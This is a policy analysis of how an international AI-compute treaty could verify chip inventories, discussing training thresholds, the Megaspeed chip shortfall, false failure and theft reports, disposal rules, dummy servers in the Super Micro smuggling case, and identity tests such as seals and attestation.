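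The draft also bans further training of existing models, known as post-training, above 10²³ operations, but chip accounting is of little use for enforcing this lower limit. Thirteen chips could reach it in 90 days. The draft lets anyone keep a cluster of just under 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and such a cluster could pass the limit in about eleven weeks without any chip going missing, so even a correct count of declared chips would not reveal the violation. Accounting is better suited to the 10²⁴ limit, which the largest exempt cluster would need two years to reach.

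### Why the number will not stay fixed

Compute has no equivalent of plutonium's critical mass, which is fixed by nuclear physics. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They cautiously chose 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

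Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a treaty meant to keep that ability out of reach has to lower its limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed halved, the limit would have to halve to keep the same protection, and the significant quantity over 90 days would fall to about 64 chips. A law meant to single out the most powerful models of the day, by contrast, has to raise its threshold as they grow. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. One group of researchers therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

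The speed that chips reach in practice is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues call half the theoretical maximum realistic but optimistic. A hurried team in a covert facility, with makeshift links between its servers, might manage a quarter and would then need about 257 chips. It is safer for the verifier to assume that the team is competent and needs fewer. A newer chip that is twice as fast would also halve the number of chips needed, but not the number of H100-equivalents, which is a good reason to state the threshold in that unit.

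A treaty would therefore have to treat its significant quantity as a policy choice and revise it. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the training limits at once for security reasons, but the governing council must approve the change for it to last beyond thirty days. If that official cut the limit tenfold, inspectors would have to detect losses as small as 13 chips, which they could do only if they already had spare staff and equipment.

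### The argument for chip accounting

In a state with a million H100s, 129 chips are 0.013% of the stock. The 8 kg of plutonium that inspectors cannot reliably detect at Rokkasho is 0.1% of a year's throughput, nearly eight times as large a share. Chip accounting is plausible all the same because inspectors can count chips. Its advocates want to conclude that a state which diverted a significant quantity of compute would probably be caught in time, and so has good reason not to try. That follows if five premises hold:

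1. The opening inventory is complete. On the day the accounts begin, the books list every chip the state has.
2. Identities cannot be copied. One chip cannot answer for two, and a worthless object cannot answer for a chip.
3. Removals are verified. A chip comes off the books only after the verifier has confirmed what happened to it.
4. Samples are random and cover the whole stock. Inspectors cannot examine a million chips at every visit, so each chip must have a chance of selection that the state can neither predict nor change.
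5. A shortfall brings a response. If nothing happens after an alarm, the accounts merely record the cheating.

A state needs only one of these to be false. If it falsely certifies that a chip was destroyed, even excellent sampling will not catch the missing chip, because that chip is no longer in the population that inspectors sample.

The premises do not have to hold perfectly, however. The opening inventory can omit some chips as long as they total less than a significant quantity. For chip identities, Ansari argues that hardware meant to withstand a state should be tamper-evident, as in IAEA verification, but need not be tamper-proof. By that standard, it would be enough that nobody can copy a chip's identity without leaving traces that an inspector can find. This seems the right standard, since a state with its own chip laboratories may eventually defeat any protection, but it requires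 inspectors to come and look for the traces.

### Whether the opening inventory can be complete

Recording every existing chip is harder than tracking new ones. An appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues describes how this might be done, starting with the largest clusters. The table gives their target dates, the time a cluster of each size would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the methods, other than the state's own reports, that they rate as very useful to foreign verifiers.

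| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target date | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Very useful to foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellites, electricity data, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
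| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

For every cluster size, the target date falls just before a cluster could finish a forbidden run, so the schedule is sensible but has almost no slack. It also conflicts with the text of the treaty, which gives states 120 days to declare every covered cluster. The appendix estimates that finding the smallest clusters would take until the second year, so a state's register could be legally complete for more than a year and a half while still omitting some of them. The appendix gives no date for finding single chips.

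Satellite and electricity data, which foreign verifiers can partly collect without the state's help, lose most of their value for clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 129 of them need about 90 kilowatts before cooling, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply. For smaller clusters, verifiers depend more on documents and people inside the country. Sales records look the most promising of these. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. They think even classified government programs probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. But sales records identify the buyer without showing where the chips are installed, and smugglers have often used front companies as buyers. Huawei also keeps its own records and answers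 to one of the governments under inspection.

Independent estimates of chip numbers are not accurate enough to show whether a small number of chips are missing. Epoch AI publishes figures for the number of AI chips each manufacturer has sold. It bases its figure for the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon on a revenue model, its figure for Amazon mainly on a disclosure by the company, and its figure for Huawei on the estimates of outside analysts. Those analysts disagree widely. Bloomberg's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production, for example, differs by 50% from that of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Figures like these can expose a grossly false declaration, but to rule out 129 hidden chips in a stock of a million, a verifier would need a figure accurate to about one part in 8,000.

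Even a very good census would fall short of that. If it found 99% of the million chips, the remaining 10,000 could carry out 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, assuming the state could link them without loss. More frequent counts would make no difference, because inspectors count only the chips on record.

The error becomes more serious if the treaty also shrinks the stock. Under one simple deal, each side would destroy a large share of its chips while the other watched, and nobody would have to monitor what the chips compute. Suppose a state owns a million chips, declares 950,000 and hides 50,000, or 5%. It then destroys 90% of the declared chips, which leaves 95,000. The hidden chips are now more than a third of its remaining chips, and its real stock is about 50% larger than the other side believes. An estimate within 5% might be good enough for an agreement to destroy 20% of all chips, but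 it would be a poor basis for destroying 90%.

The verifier has some advantages. Companies compiled most of their existing records for tax, insurance and customs before there was a treaty to evade, and falsifying years of these records consistently afterwards is difficult. Scher and colleagues propose that states gather intelligence on one another's clusters before the treaty takes effect, then send staff to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone removing chips. A hidden stock also shrinks as its chips fail, if factory monitoring prevents the state from replacing them. Still, this premise is the least likely of the five to hold in a large country, so a verifier has to search for undeclared chips as well as count the declared ones.

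### The Megaspeed shortfall

There is no treaty register to test, but a commercial audit in 2025 found something close to a chip shortfall. Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, installs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers and rents them to customers including China's Alibaba. American rules generally allow such rentals. Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to Thairath Online's summary of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

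Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming four fifths of them were B200s, a newer and faster model. That is about 860 times the significant quantity for a 90-day interval. If all the missing chips worked and could be linked without loss, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in two and a half hours.

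Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company "counted every one". Nvidia has not published the number it found in the warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Part of the gap may be due to timing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that at least 17,544 of the imported chips arrived in November 2025, although Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed that June. If the auditors finished counting before this delivery, the gap at the time was closer to 32,500. Converting between units may also have introduced errors, because Nvidia's staff catalogued servers and racks, while the 86,000 figure is the equivalent in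 GPUs. A conversion mistake could account for thousands of chips, but hardly for 50,000.

Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 too low. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia had also told Bloomberg that its inventory checks found everything where it should be. It is unclear whether the 50,000 chips missing from the count are the same ones the auditors could not find. If they are, Nvidia's statement could have been sincere, because auditors who start from an incomplete opening inventory can find every chip on it and never look for the rest.

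US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. The rule does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. C4ADS (2026), a group that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China. Those possible ties justify further scrutiny but don't show where any chip is. Singapore is also investigating. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that police there questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive and, according to the prime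 minister, released her because there was no basis for prosecution.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says it complies with American export controls. In November 2026, about a year after the audit, it announced that a US law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). A list of serial numbers with an address for each chip would settle most of the dispute, and the draft treaty would have required such a list from the start. Because the law firm works for Megaspeed, outsiders would still want to pick entries from the list and inspect those chips in person.

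## False reports of failure, theft and destruction

A state could declare every chip it owns and still build a secret stock by recording removals that never took place. Chips leave data centers for many legitimate reasons. They fail, go back to the manufacturer, go missing in transit, burn in accidents or are scrapped. In each case, an inspector can start by working out what should still exist if the record is true.

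| Reason in the records | What a false entry would claim | What should exist if the entry is true |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A working chip no longer runs | The dead chip |
| Return to the manufacturer | A chip went for repair, when it really went elsewhere | The chip at the depot, or the depot's record of a replacement |
| Theft | Criminals took chips that the state itself moved | Police and insurance files, perhaps some recovered goods |
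| Accident | A fire or flood destroyed chips that had already left | Debris from the right number of chips |
| Scrapping | A shredder destroyed chips that still run | Remains, and a witness |

Theft is the hardest claim to check because a stolen chip leaves nothing behind at the site. But false reports of failure are probably the bigger worry, because real failures are so common that a few false reports would not stand out.

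### How often chips fail

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3, a large language model, on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, a figure that Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites in its study of a newer cluster. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Over a year, that would be:

*(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% of chips*

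If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, a state with a million H100s would lose about 91,000 a year. It would need only 129 H100s to reach the draft treaty's training limit in 90 days.

But most interruptions don't permanently damage a chip. Thousands of chips must stay synchronized during training, so a brief fault in one stops the whole job, and engineers can often restart it on the same hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites two figures for the share of failures resolved this way: 22.7% in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% in a study with 256 GPUs.

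Lablup's own data show that many faults are mild. Over 55 days in 2025, the company recorded 17 failures in a group of 63 servers containing 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Ten produced GPU error codes, equivalent to 13% of chips a year, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Nvidia's recommended remedy was to restart the software in two of the ten cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. It didn't recommend replacing the chip in any of them, though a reset doesn't always cure the fault.

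Counting interruptions also counts the same bad machine several times. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to only seven servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, their paper, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about one interruption a year for every ten GPUs. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation caused 205 of the 678 interruptions, so the rate comparable to Llama 3's 9% is about 3%. It could be as high as 5%, because some faults listed under server connections also involved GPUs.

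None of these studies measured permanent failures. If the two restart figures applied to GPU faults, which is a big assumption, Llama 3's 9% would fall to between 2.5% and 7%, and the newer 3% to between 1% and 2.5%. Early data from H100s at Delta, an American academic supercomputer, also suggest that only a small share of errors involve lasting damage. *Story of Two GPUs* counts 112 errors there, only 15 of the kinds that the 2025 paper associates with memory that has run out of spare rows.

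Even at a failure rate of 1% a year, a state with a million chips would lose 10,000 annually, or 129 about every five days. To divert 129 chips in a year by reporting them as failed, it would need to add one false report for every 78 true ones.

An unusual failure rate would not prove much either, since honest operators differ so widely. IBM has had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the engineers who trained BlueLM, a small language model, cut their daily rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring problems. Newer hardware isn't always more reliable. An H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). A single year's total would expose only gross exaggeration, though a verifier could do somewhat better by comparing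 failure rates over several years.

### Dead chips that still work

A chip truthfully reported as failed may still be useful. Three quarters of the GPU faults in Meta's newer job were in the memory, and *Leto* explains that after some memory errors the system can block off the damaged part and keep using the rest. Other chips run but occasionally give wrong answers without warning. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues needed between several hours and several days to find the cause of such errors, so inspectors cannot expect a faulty chip to fail whenever they test it.

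Operators of large clusters have good reason to discard chips like these. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times engineers left a server out of a job, and the engineers repeatedly excluded two of the three because training had slowed down. BlueLM's engineers excluded machines that had failed before, even after repair, because those machines were more likely to fail again.

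A covert facility could tolerate less reliable chips than a large training cluster. The Llama 3 training run stopped about every three hours, but at the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 129 chips would stop once every 16 days. If its chips were ten times less reliable, it would stop every day or two, which would be inconvenient but manageable. A verifier should therefore count chips that an operator calls unreliable as working chips.

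An operator can also recover capacity by salvaging good parts from broken servers. Meta attributed most of the interruptions in its newer job to causes other than the GPU's processor or memory. If an operator writes off a whole server because of a bad drive, it also writes off up to eight good chips, and the good parts of two broken servers may make one that works. The records therefore need to identify which chip failed, and the verifier should not accept "server scrapped" as an explanation for the loss of eight chips.

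### Real thefts

Reports of stolen chips can be true. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* relays an October 2026 NBC investigation, which found that thieves had stolen more than $100 million worth of computing and related equipment in transit since June. One theft in Reno, Nevada, earlier that year was worth $38 million. The gangs hack accounts, ram vehicles and fake GPS signals, and they have ties to international crime networks. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes attacks on shipments from Silicon Valley to Southern California.

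Thieves also target warehouses. In December 2024 they stole more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from one in California, the day before the chips were due at a server factory, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026).

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $38 million would buy about 1,200 H100s, over nine times the 129 needed for a forbidden run. The Reno theft may have involved far fewer AI chips, since thieves also take other equipment and newer chips cost more. Still, a single genuine theft could remove more computing power from view than the verifier is supposed to miss.

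Thefts are rare compared with failures. At a rate of $100 million in five months, thefts would total $240 million a year, or about 0.03% of the nearly $700 billion that five American technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The comparison is crude because the budgets include buildings and the stolen goods include much besides chips. The same share of a million chips would be about 340 a year, far fewer than the 10,000 that might fail, but a single theft report can account for hundreds of chips.

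Stolen goods sometimes reappear. Investigators near Chicago recovered two trailers in June 2026, one with $1 million of data center equipment reported stolen in Florida. The other held copper wire, and its tracker was still transmitting, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*. Rogelberg describes thieves who broke into two trailers, found sand and left the trailers by the road, where a friend of a company executive happened to see them. If police recover chips, inspectors can match the serial numbers to the theft report. A state that reported many thefts and never recovered a chip would look suspicious, but chips can also stay missing after a real theft. Some hardware stolen in America goes to China, where American police are unlikely to find it.

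A GPS record of a truck's journey is weak evidence for either side because the signals can be faked. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has developed a detector for false GPS signals because criminal networks already use them to steal loaded trucks. Baker proposes using video cameras and GPS devices in transit, along with security for the vehicles. Baker expects that good security along the whole route would allow investigators to trace a loss to a particular vehicle, its owner and the state responsible, or possibly to an international heist.

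The 14 days' notice that the draft treaty requires before a transfer would also help expose false reports of theft. Inspectors may have been watching an announced shipment, and a state that reports a theft from an unannounced one has already broken the rules.

The draft does not specify how to record a stolen chip. Article V(7), on decommissioned chips, covers those that are "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned." Read literally, this means stolen chips stay in the records indefinitely. That seems right, because a stolen chip is outside monitoring whoever has it, and the verifier can list it as missing without accusing the state of taking it.

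### Rules for disposal

Under Article V(7) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip stays in the inventory until the verifier certifies its destruction, so a state gains almost nothing by falsely reporting a failure. Inspectors can still ask to see every chip reported as failed. The state may destroy chips only under oversight and by a method the verifier approves, and it needs express permission to salvage or resell parts. To benefit from a false report, the state would have to present something else as the dead chip, or deceive or bribe whoever witnesses its destruction.

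Baker's system would let states keep advanced AI chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities", except for limited periods in transit. The elimination facilities would have inspectors and cameras to catch states removing chips that they report as melted. Alternatively, Baker suggests a compulsory storage period long enough for chips to become unusable or obsolete before disposal.

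Under a fixed training limit, obsolescence may not make stored chips safe. A well-preserved H100 will be as fast in five years as it is now, and with better algorithms it may help train a more dangerous model. However, inspectors can keep checking chips in storage, whereas a later count cannot correct a destruction certificate if the wrong object was shredded. It would be sensible to keep chips under seal while their identity is in doubt and destroy only those that inspectors have positively identified.

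Shavit proposes updating the directory of chip owners whenever someone reports a chip as damaged. If a large number of one owner's chips were lost or "destroyed beyond recognition", the verifier could investigate. This would be useful, but Shavit expects such cases to be rare and doesn't say how many losses should trigger an investigation. If ten companies each lost 13 chips, no single loss would look large, but the total would exceed 129. When the suspect is a government, the verifier should add up the unexplained losses of every company in the country and start investigating well before the total reaches the significant quantity.

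These rules work best when inspectors first read the chip's identifier and test that the chip is genuine, then stay with it until the machine has destroyed it, and only then sign the certificate. If they leave the room after the test, the certificate is much weaker evidence that the chip was destroyed.

### Waste, missiles and chemical weapons

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with material that an operator says is gone. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 lets a state deduct waste from its books if it has measured the material and disposed of it in a form unfit for further nuclear use. The state may also deduct accidental losses and thefts, but it must send the agency a special report if a loss may exceed an agreed limit. This leniency is hard to avoid with plutonium, since nobody can recover all of a spill for inspection. A broken chip is still a solid object, so a chip treaty can require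 operators to present it to inspectors.

Baker notes that ordinary inspections do not cover certain nuclear wastes at all. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter later agreement, let inspectors visit this waste at 24 hours' notice, but the inspectors have no authority to verify the accounts there. The IAEA lists overstating discards as a method of concealment, so a chip treaty should require the same checks for scrapped chips as for working ones.

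Arms-control treaties are a closer precedent because they too deal with countable objects. Under a 1987 treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 of them. Under START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, each side cut up bombers and left the pieces in the open for the other's satellites to photograph. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors stay on site while plants destroy declared weapons. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared chemical weapons factories, and inspectors have verified that most of these factories were destroyed.

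The parties did not always agree on what counted as destroyed. Baker reports that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. A chip treaty could easily run into the same dispute, because an AI chip comes with memory, a circuit board and a cooler. The certificate should cover the processor, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, because someone could remove it before crushing the board.

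The destruction of chips is also harder to verify than the destruction of missiles. Inspectors cannot observe chips by satellite, and if 1% of a million chips failed each year, they would have to certify the destruction of 10,000 chips annually, nearly four times the total number of missiles eliminated under the 1987 INF Treaty.

### When there is no chip to hand over

Some honest operators will be unable to produce the dead chip. Suppose a fire destroys a hall with 1,024 H100s. In the debris, inspectors can read the identifiers of 900 and find the remains of another 100 that they cannot identify. They find no trace of the last 24. The shortfall is 24 if inspectors count all the remains, but 124, nearly enough for a forbidden run, if they count only the chips they can identify.

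The larger figure is safer to carry forward because an unidentifiable lump may come from some other chip, but that figure need not imply guilt. Investigators can check camera footage, the fire service's records and the date of the last inspection. The debris would matter much more if that inspection was 11 months before the fire than if it was the day before, which would have left the state little time to remove 124 chips. Because a fire is an emergency, the draft would let the state move the surviving chips first and report afterwards. Inspectors would need to count those chips as carefully as the remains.

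Fragments from a crusher raise the same difficulty, and the operator has less excuse. An operator who has already shredded a batch, perhaps from habit, can offer only the fragments and a list of serial numbers. Even if the weight is right, it doesn't show which chips the fragments came from. The verifier should refuse the certificate and keep the whole batch on the inventory. Otherwise a cheat could ignore the ban on unsupervised destruction without penalty.

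Repairs abroad leave the chip intact but put it under another government's control. The draft presumes approval for transfers between member states and requires the sender and recipient to coordinate with the verifier on the route and receipt. The verifier can then match the sender's list to the depot's, as the IAEA matches shipments of nuclear material. Matching works less well if the depot belongs to a close ally willing to sign for chips it never received, so inspectors would need access to the depot. If the depot is in a country outside the treaty, the simplest rule would be to send no chips there.

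### What honest operators would pay

Operators would not tolerate these controls if engineers had to wait for an inspector after every fault. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, and operators keep spare machines ready to take over. The controls should therefore begin when a chip leaves the building. Inside, engineers could reset, swap and set aside chips as they do now, as long as they kept the records up to date.

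The 14-day notice for transfers would delay repairs. If 3% of chips had to be sent off-site for repair each year and each waited an extra 14 days, the wait would idle about 0.1% of the fleet at any time. At 9%, it would idle about 0.35%. Large operators could reduce this by sending regular batches to a depot under a standing approval.

Watching the destruction would not take long. If a team needed five minutes to check a chip and see it destroyed, 10,000 chips would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The ban on salvage might cost operators more, because they would lose the resale value of the spare parts. The draft lets the verifier make exceptions, and coolers and power supplies seem safe to exempt once someone has accounted for the processor.

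Travel would be a heavier burden on the inspectors. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide. Quarterly disposal visits to 1,000 data centers would mean 4,000 inspections a year, while the IAEA conducted about 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Weekly visits to 20 elimination facilities would mean only 1,040 a year, but the dead chips would have to travel to those facilities by road, with the same risk of theft as new chips.

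## Dummy hardware in place of real chips

A state can divert a chip and leave a dummy in its place in the rack. The count still matches the records, so there is no shortfall to investigate, whereas a state that falsely reports a chip as broken still has to produce a broken chip. Substitution therefore challenges the second premise of chip accounting, that one chip cannot be counted as two and a worthless object cannot be counted as a chip. Whether the premise holds depends on how good the dummy is and how closely inspectors look.

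### Four grades of dummy

The simplest dummy is a server case with the right labels and no working chips inside. It will deceive someone who only reads the labels. A dead chip is more convincing because it is a real chip that doesn't run. Dead chips are also plentiful, but under the draft treaty's disposal rule each one keeps its own entry in the register. A state that passes one off as a working chip will therefore have one fewer dead chip than the register lists, unless it has bought dead chips that were never registered.

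A weaker genuine chip still runs, answers queries and draws power. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market, shares the H100's silicon design but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. Suppose a state replaces 129 H100s at a declared site, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in 90 days, with 129 H20s. Every slot still holds a working Nvidia chip, but the site has lost about 110 H100-equivalents. If the H20s came from another declared site, they are now missing there. If they came from a hidden stock, the state has given up 19 H100-equivalents of secret capacity to gain 129, so undeclared old chips are more useful to a cheat than their speed suggests.

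Finally, the state may show inspectors a genuine chip of the right type at one site, then show the same chip at another site under a second serial number. The chip to which the second number belongs is in a covert facility.

### Defects in nuclear fuel and in chips

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sorts falsified items by how much of the declared material is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of it is missing, as when a dummy replaces a whole fuel assembly. In a partial defect, some of the material is still there, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

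An empty case and a dead chip are both gross defects when measured by computing capacity, even though the dead chip is physically complete. An H20 in place of an H100 is a partial defect. A rack of 72 GPUs with one missing has lost 1.4% of its capacity, which is a bias defect, but inspectors who test each GPU separately will find one gross defect. Testing smaller units makes a subtle loss obvious but requires many more tests. A chip shown twice has no defect, and corresponds to what nuclear inspectors call borrowing.

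Dummy nuclear fuel is easier to detect than dummy chips because real fuel is radioactive. Fresh assemblies give off gamma rays characteristic of uranium and spent ones glow in water, so a steel dummy usually stands out. An assembly with only some of its rods replaced is harder to spot, since the remaining rods still glow. For such cases, the IAEA approved a scanner in 2017 that uses the assembly's gamma rays to build a cross-section and can show individual missing rods. A switched-off H100 gives off nothing comparable, so inspectors have to run it to learn whether it can still do what the register lists.

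### The Super Micro case

The best-documented example of dummy AI hardware comes from a smuggling case. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to send its servers to China without an export licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

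The price in a separate alleged smuggling attempt allows a rough estimate of how many chips that was. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2023 order for 750 AI servers at $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy around 2,250 servers. With eight chips each, they would hold 18,000 chips, about 140 times the 129 needed for a forbidden run.

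The Department of Justice alleges that, to hide the gap, the group set up thousands of "non-working, physical replicas" of the servers at the places where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro's compliance staff audited the stock in August 2025. The group later staged some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the work.

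As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Prosecutors accuse one defendant of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-center space for everything it had bought.

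In March, prosecutors did not explain what first exposed the scheme or whether the dummies deceived either team of inspectors. The Commerce inspection took place in December 2025. On 8 December 2026, the attorney general said the investigation had been running for over a year, so the government may well have suspected the buyer before its inspectors arrived. The size of the orders would have been one reason for suspicion, since a company that buys thousands of servers needs somewhere to run them.

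Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that one of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Prosecutors say Sun is one of the two people in the footage. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. A new indictment in December added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, who is also a fugitive. The Department of Justice, in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), accuses Shao of using front companies to order servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the cloud company whose chips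 Nvidia had trouble finding. Megaspeed has denied smuggling.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers went to China, but the details about the dummies remain allegations against the others. If those details are right, the dummies were of the lowest grade, and inspectors could have detected them by unpacking one at random and switching it on. The servers were in boxes in a warehouse, and thousands of dead machines would have been much harder to explain in a working data center.

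### Labels, seals, weight and images

Inspectors have five main tests of whether a chip is the one in the register. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Empty case | Dead chip | Weaker chip | Chip shown at two sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and serial numbers | No | No | No | Only if nobody changes the label |
| Seals | If swapped after sealing | If swapped after sealing | If swapped after sealing | Yes, if sealed before the first count |
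| Weighing and imaging | Usually | No | Sometimes | No |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timed workload | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if both sites run it at once |

The checks in the last two rows work only if the reply comes from the machine in front of the inspectors. Attestation also requires that nobody has copied a chip's secret key.

A label does not prove that a chip is real, because it could have been attached to a dummy. Reading a label takes seconds, although inspectors may have to shut down a server and open it to see the labels on the chips. They can get serial numbers faster from the server's software, but the operator controls that software and can make it report any number. Checking labels is still useful because it catches honest mix-ups and forces a cheat to forge specific details that a later, better test can show to be false.

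An intact seal proves that nobody has opened a box or rack since an inspector closed it. It preserves the result of an earlier test, so if nobody tested the chips before the box was sealed, they may be dummies. Seals cause little disruption for chips in storage, but they could cause considerable disruption in a running data center, where engineers need to reach the hardware. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a rack of 72 has a failure about every 17 days. Engineers can fix many of those with a restart, but even if only one in ten required them to open the rack, the average seal would last less than six months. Each time they break a seal, either inspectors have to visit again or nobody can vouch for the rack for a period.

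Weighing a server can reveal an empty case, unless the cheat has added ballast, but little else. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, while the silicon in its eight processors weighs around 12 grams, or 0.01% of the total. An X-ray reveals more, because it can show whether there are processors on the boards and roughly how they are laid out. It would expose many weaker chips of a different design. But a broken H100 looks like a working one, and an H20 contains the same silicon design. Imaging is also slow. At 15 minutes per server, scanning a site with 128 servers would take 32 hours, and each server would be out of use while inspectors removed it, scanned it and put it back.

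### Attestation and the secret key

Attestation checks for a secret key inside the chip, which a cheat cannot copy from the outside. Each chip's key is a long number stored in its circuits during manufacture, and the manufacturer publishes a matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip combines with its secret key to produce a signature. The verifier then checks the signature against the public key. A cheat cannot reuse recorded signatures because the random number is new each time. The H100 already contains such a key, but many older chips do not.

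A correct answer proves that a device holding the key was working a moment ago, so an empty case or a dead chip cannot give one. A chip can sign only with its own key, so a chip shown twice cannot answer under the second serial number, and a weaker chip can be identified because the manufacturer's records link its key to its real model. The exchange takes seconds and reveals nothing about the operator's work, which makes it the least burdensome of the strong tests. However, it cannot check chips in boxes, because they have no power.

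The signature check depends on each key staying inside one chip, because any small computer with the key could produce the same signature. A state that learned a chip's key could leave such a computer in the rack to answer every challenge and use the chip elsewhere. The signature would be valid, so the verifier would have no way of knowing that the key had leaked. To hide 129 chips, the state would have to obtain the key to each one without destroying the chip, which must still work in the covert facility.

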